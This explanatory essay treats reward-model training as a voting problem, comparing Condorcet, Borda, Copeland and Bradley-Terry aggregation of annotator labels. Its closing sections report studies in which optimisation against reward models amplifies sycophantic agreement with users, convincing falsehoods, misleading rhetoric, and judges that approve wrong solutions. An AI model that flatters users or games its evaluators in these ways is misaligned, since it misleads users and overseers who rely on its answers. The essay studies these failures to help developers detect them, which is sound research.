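A reward model's scores imply a ranking of all the answers to a prompt, while the labels only compare pairs. Condorcet faced the same problem. In the earlier example, 13 voters prefer a to b by 8 votes to 5, b to c by 11 to 2, and c to a by 7 to 6. Peyton Young reconstructed Condorcet's aim in 1988 as finding the ranking that makes these votes most probable. If each voter gets each pair right independently with probability p, a ranking that agrees with k of the 39 votes makes them probable in proportion to

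$$p^{k}(1-p)^{39-k}$$

If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand and p is 0.6, each ranking has the following probability:

| Ranking, best first | Votes it agrees with | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 25 | 55% |
| b, c, a | 23 | 24% |
| b, a, c | 22 | 16% |
| c, a, b | 17 | 2% |
| a, c, b | 16 | 1% |
| c, b, a | 14 | under 1% |

The first ranking is the most likely for any p above one half, but its top answer, a, isn't always the most likely to be best. With p at 0.6, a is best with probability 56% and b with probability 41%. With p at 0.55, b leads by 45% to 43%, because b comes first in both the second and third rankings. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) summarises Young's general result that, when votes are noisy enough, the option most likely to be best is the winner by Borda count, which adds up each option's votes across all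 its comparisons. Here b has 16 such votes, a has 14 and c has 9.

Procaccia and colleagues point out that voters in Condorcet's model can contradict themselves, because each voter judges every pair separately. With three options and p at 0.6, 24% of voters would report a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The later Mallows model allows only consistent rankings and leads to the same rule for choosing the collective ranking. That rule is hard to compute when there are many options.

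### Is a cycle noise or taste?

On the witness reading, the cycle arose by chance. If a is better than c, a majority of 13 voters who are each right 60% of the time will still choose c about 23% of the time. Overriding the 7-to-6 vote probably corrects a mistake.

The same pattern can arise when nobody has made a mistake. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example, here with 99 people. One third rank the answers a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by 66 to 33. Whichever answer the developer puts first, two thirds of the people prefer the same other answer. Discarding one of the majorities to get a consistent ranking would overrule 66 people. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls the search for a hidden truth "objective" social choice and the usual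 approach, which judges an outcome by people's preferences, "subjective".

The size of the majorities helps to tell the two apart. If a were better than c and 99 independent voters were each right 60% of the time, the chance of 66 or more votes for c would be below one in a million. A cycle with lopsided majorities among many voters therefore suggests real differences of taste, although annotators who applied a different standard to each pair could also produce one.

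### The noise model inside a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use, can also be read as a model of labeler error. Condorcet assumed the same probability p of a correct label for every pair, whereas in Bradley-Terry p rises with the gap in scores. The Bradley-Terry assumption is probably more realistic, since labelers in OpenAI's summary project agreed more often on easy comparisons. Fitting the scores is again maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

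The two theories of error can produce different rankings from the same votes. Fitted to the 39 votes above, Bradley-Terry scores b highest, about 0.2 points above a and about 0.7 points above c. It predicts that 55% of people will prefer b to a, although 8 of the 13 voters preferred a.

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) shows that only some common voting rules are maximum-likelihood estimators for a model with independent votes, but that any rule is one for some model if votes may depend on one another. Being a maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore a weak recommendation without some reason to believe the assumed model of how voters err.

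The Bradley-Terry model also assumes competence, because under it people are always more likely to choose the answer with the higher score. If most annotators prefer a fluent falsehood to the truth, the model can fit their labels only by scoring the falsehood higher. More labels of the same kind would make this score more precise but would not correct the error.

### When annotators differ in unrecorded ways

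In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the standard the annotator applied or a brief lapse of attention. They prove that a Bradley-Terry score fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, defined here as an answer's average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

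Suppose 60% of people like a neutral answer best, then an excited one, then the same excited answer with emojis. The other 40% like the excited answer best, then the one with emojis, then the neutral one.

| Answer | Against neutral | Against excited | Against emojis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Excited | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Emojis | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

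The excited answer gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer the neutral answer to both others. The neutral answer would win if the one with emojis were removed, so the fitted ranking can depend on which other answers the developer included. The rule also lets people gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer emojis to plain excitement, the excited answer's average would fall to 40% and the neutral one would win.

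Borda count can be a reasonable rule for matters of taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare it with ranking answers by how much they benefit people on average. The two rankings agree if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every answer. They can differ when an answer matters enormously to a few people. In the team's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave out the grants, which greatly harms the students who need the money. The team proves that, in general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

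Hidden context can also include which instructions an annotator received. Anthropic's public dataset combines comparisons labeled for helpfulness with others labeled for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained on helpfulness labels on 52.4%, and the combined one on 25.1%. Even if both sets of annotators followed their instructions well, as they may have, the combined model's score measured neither helpfulness nor harmlessness.

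The team proposes learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Ranking answers by the low end of that range penalises those that score well under one standard but badly under another. In one version, this cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Majority labels or every vote?

A developer with several labels per comparison can train on each pair's majority label or on all the votes, which amounts to training on vote shares. Xiao and colleagues prove that training on majority labels makes the reward model rank answers by the Copeland rule, which counts how many others each answer beats, instead of by Borda count. The neutral answer beats two others, the excited answer beats one, and the answer with emojis beats none, so the neutral answer comes first. More generally, an answer that beats every alternative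 by majority vote always gets the highest score. The proof assumes that every annotator has a consistent ranking of all the answers and that the reward model is free to score each answer separately.

In the cycle with 13 voters, each answer beats one other, so majority labels produce a three-way tie. The same votes therefore have three different results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Young's most likely ranking | a, then b, then c |
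| Bradley-Terry on every vote | b, then a, then c |
| Bradley-Terry on majority labels | Three-way tie |

Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why RLHF works well despite the problems with Borda count. If exactly one annotator labels each pair of answers to a prompt, every recorded vote is unanimous, so an answer that beats all the others in the records gets the highest score. This guarantee applies only to the records, not to the population's preferences. If a randomly chosen person labels each pair in the example about tone, the neutral answer beats both others in the records 36% of the time, the excited answer does so 40% of the time, and the records form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time.

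The result also doesn't cover pooling across prompts. If a reward model is trained on thousands of prompts with the same three kinds of answer and doesn't distinguish between the prompts, the single labels add up to vote shares, and the excited answer wins again. Majority labels from three people per pair wouldn't change this, because the neutral answer would win an average of 65% of its comparisons and the excited one 68%. With five people per pair, the neutral answer would lead by 68% to 66%.

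For the witness reading, Cheng and colleagues' results are more relevant. If the model describes annotators' errors correctly, using all the labels is better. Collecting nine labels per item instead of one reduces the variance of the estimated weights about ninefold when all the labels are used, but only about threefold when they are reduced to a majority label. If the model is wrong, for instance because annotators differ in skill, majority labels still improve the estimates at roughly the same rate as before, while extra labels per item may stop helping the method that uses all of them. These rates are approximations for large datasets, and the proofs assume particular distributions of items.

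Training on majority labels also inflates the differences between scores. If 60% of people choose A on many similar comparisons, a reward model trained on every vote will learn 60%, which puts A's score 0.4 points ahead. One trained on majorities of five will learn 68%, which puts A almost 0.8 points ahead. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a loss of calibration because they want the model to predict individual labels. That is the right aim if the labels are a poll of tastes. If the labels are instead treated as testimony about which response is correct, the share of people who choose a response is not the probability that it is correct.

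Cheng and colleagues used 39 crowdworkers' labels for each of 108 photographs of two similar blue birds. Training on all the labels gave lower error than training on only the majority label for each photograph. It also did better on 441 images of objects that annotators found hard, though the two methods hardly differed on the full set of 10,000. But the team measured error against other annotators' labels, so the experiments can't show which method better corrects a mistake that most annotators share.

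With few labels per item, how a developer uses the votes may also matter. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that, on the same images, training on the observed votes one at a time worked better than training on their average. The difference disappeared once the full distribution of votes was available. None of these experiments involved preference labels. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls a distribution over labels especially natural when the correct label is subjective.

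### What happens when a model is trained to score well

The analysis so far has kept the answers fixed and changed only how they are scored, but developers use reward models to change the answers. Suppose a language model produces a convincing falsehood 1% of the time, and annotators always prefer it to an honest answer. On other pairs they are right 90% of the time. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one falsehood and one honest answer, so annotators' measured competence is 88%. If a reward model learns their preferences and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers, that answer will be a falsehood 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

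Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this kind of selection. Let g be 1 if an answer has some bad feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Keeping the best of N answers changes the frequency of the feature by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

When N is large, U^{N−1} is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether annotators overrate those answers, and their competence on typical answers hardly matters.

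Under gentler optimisation, the average score matters more. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a flattering reply to each of nine honest corrections, but 99% prefer a tenth, outstanding correction to the flattery. Flattery wins most comparisons, but the corrections have a slightly higher average score under Bradley-Terry, so gentle training reduces flattery. Keeping only the majority label for each comparison would discard the size of the tenth correction's margin.

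Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For about 30–40% of prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the mistake. Sampling more answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This supports the predicted mechanism, although the team measured the average scores on replies from a model instructed to agree with the user or correct the mistake.

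An earlier experiment seemed to show human competence falling sharply when a model is optimised. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages within three minutes. After the model was trained on a reward model built for the task, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. When they judged programs, with ten minutes for each, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. If every question were equally hard and people erred independently, the increase on the passage questions would reduce the accuracy of a majority of five from 63% to 34%.

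But the set-up made this outcome much more likely. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not receive the passages at all. In one version of the experiment, they restored the text and used a newer language model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study. In a reply printed in the paper's LessWrong version, Wen's team defended the missing passages as a realistic imitation of people who lack time to check long documents. The original experiment is best read as a case where the reward could track only persuasiveness, and it gives little indication of how often ordinary training has this effect.

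Newer tests give similar evidence, though most don't measure human competence before and after training. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses that the evaluator rated perfect to over 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined AI judges' mistakes in 20 combinations of models and formats. In 14 of them, the judge approved a wrong answer in at least 70% of its mistakes. These mistakes matter most in training because they reward invalid solutions.

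*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows how a judge with a fixed error rate becomes less trustworthy as a model searches harder. Let α be the share of a model's solutions to a mathematical problem that are correct, and ε the probability that an automated checker passes a wrong one. If the checker passes every correct solution, the share of passing solutions that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

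If ε, the chance that a wrong solution passes, is 5%, then about 5% of passing solutions are wrong on a problem the model solves half the time, but 49% are wrong on one it solves 5% of the time. Human experts who checked passing solutions also found that the share that were wrong rose from 28% to 35% and then 49% as the model needed more attempts to find one that passed. A developer who measured annotators' competence before training should therefore measure it again on the trained model's answers, especially those with the highest scores.
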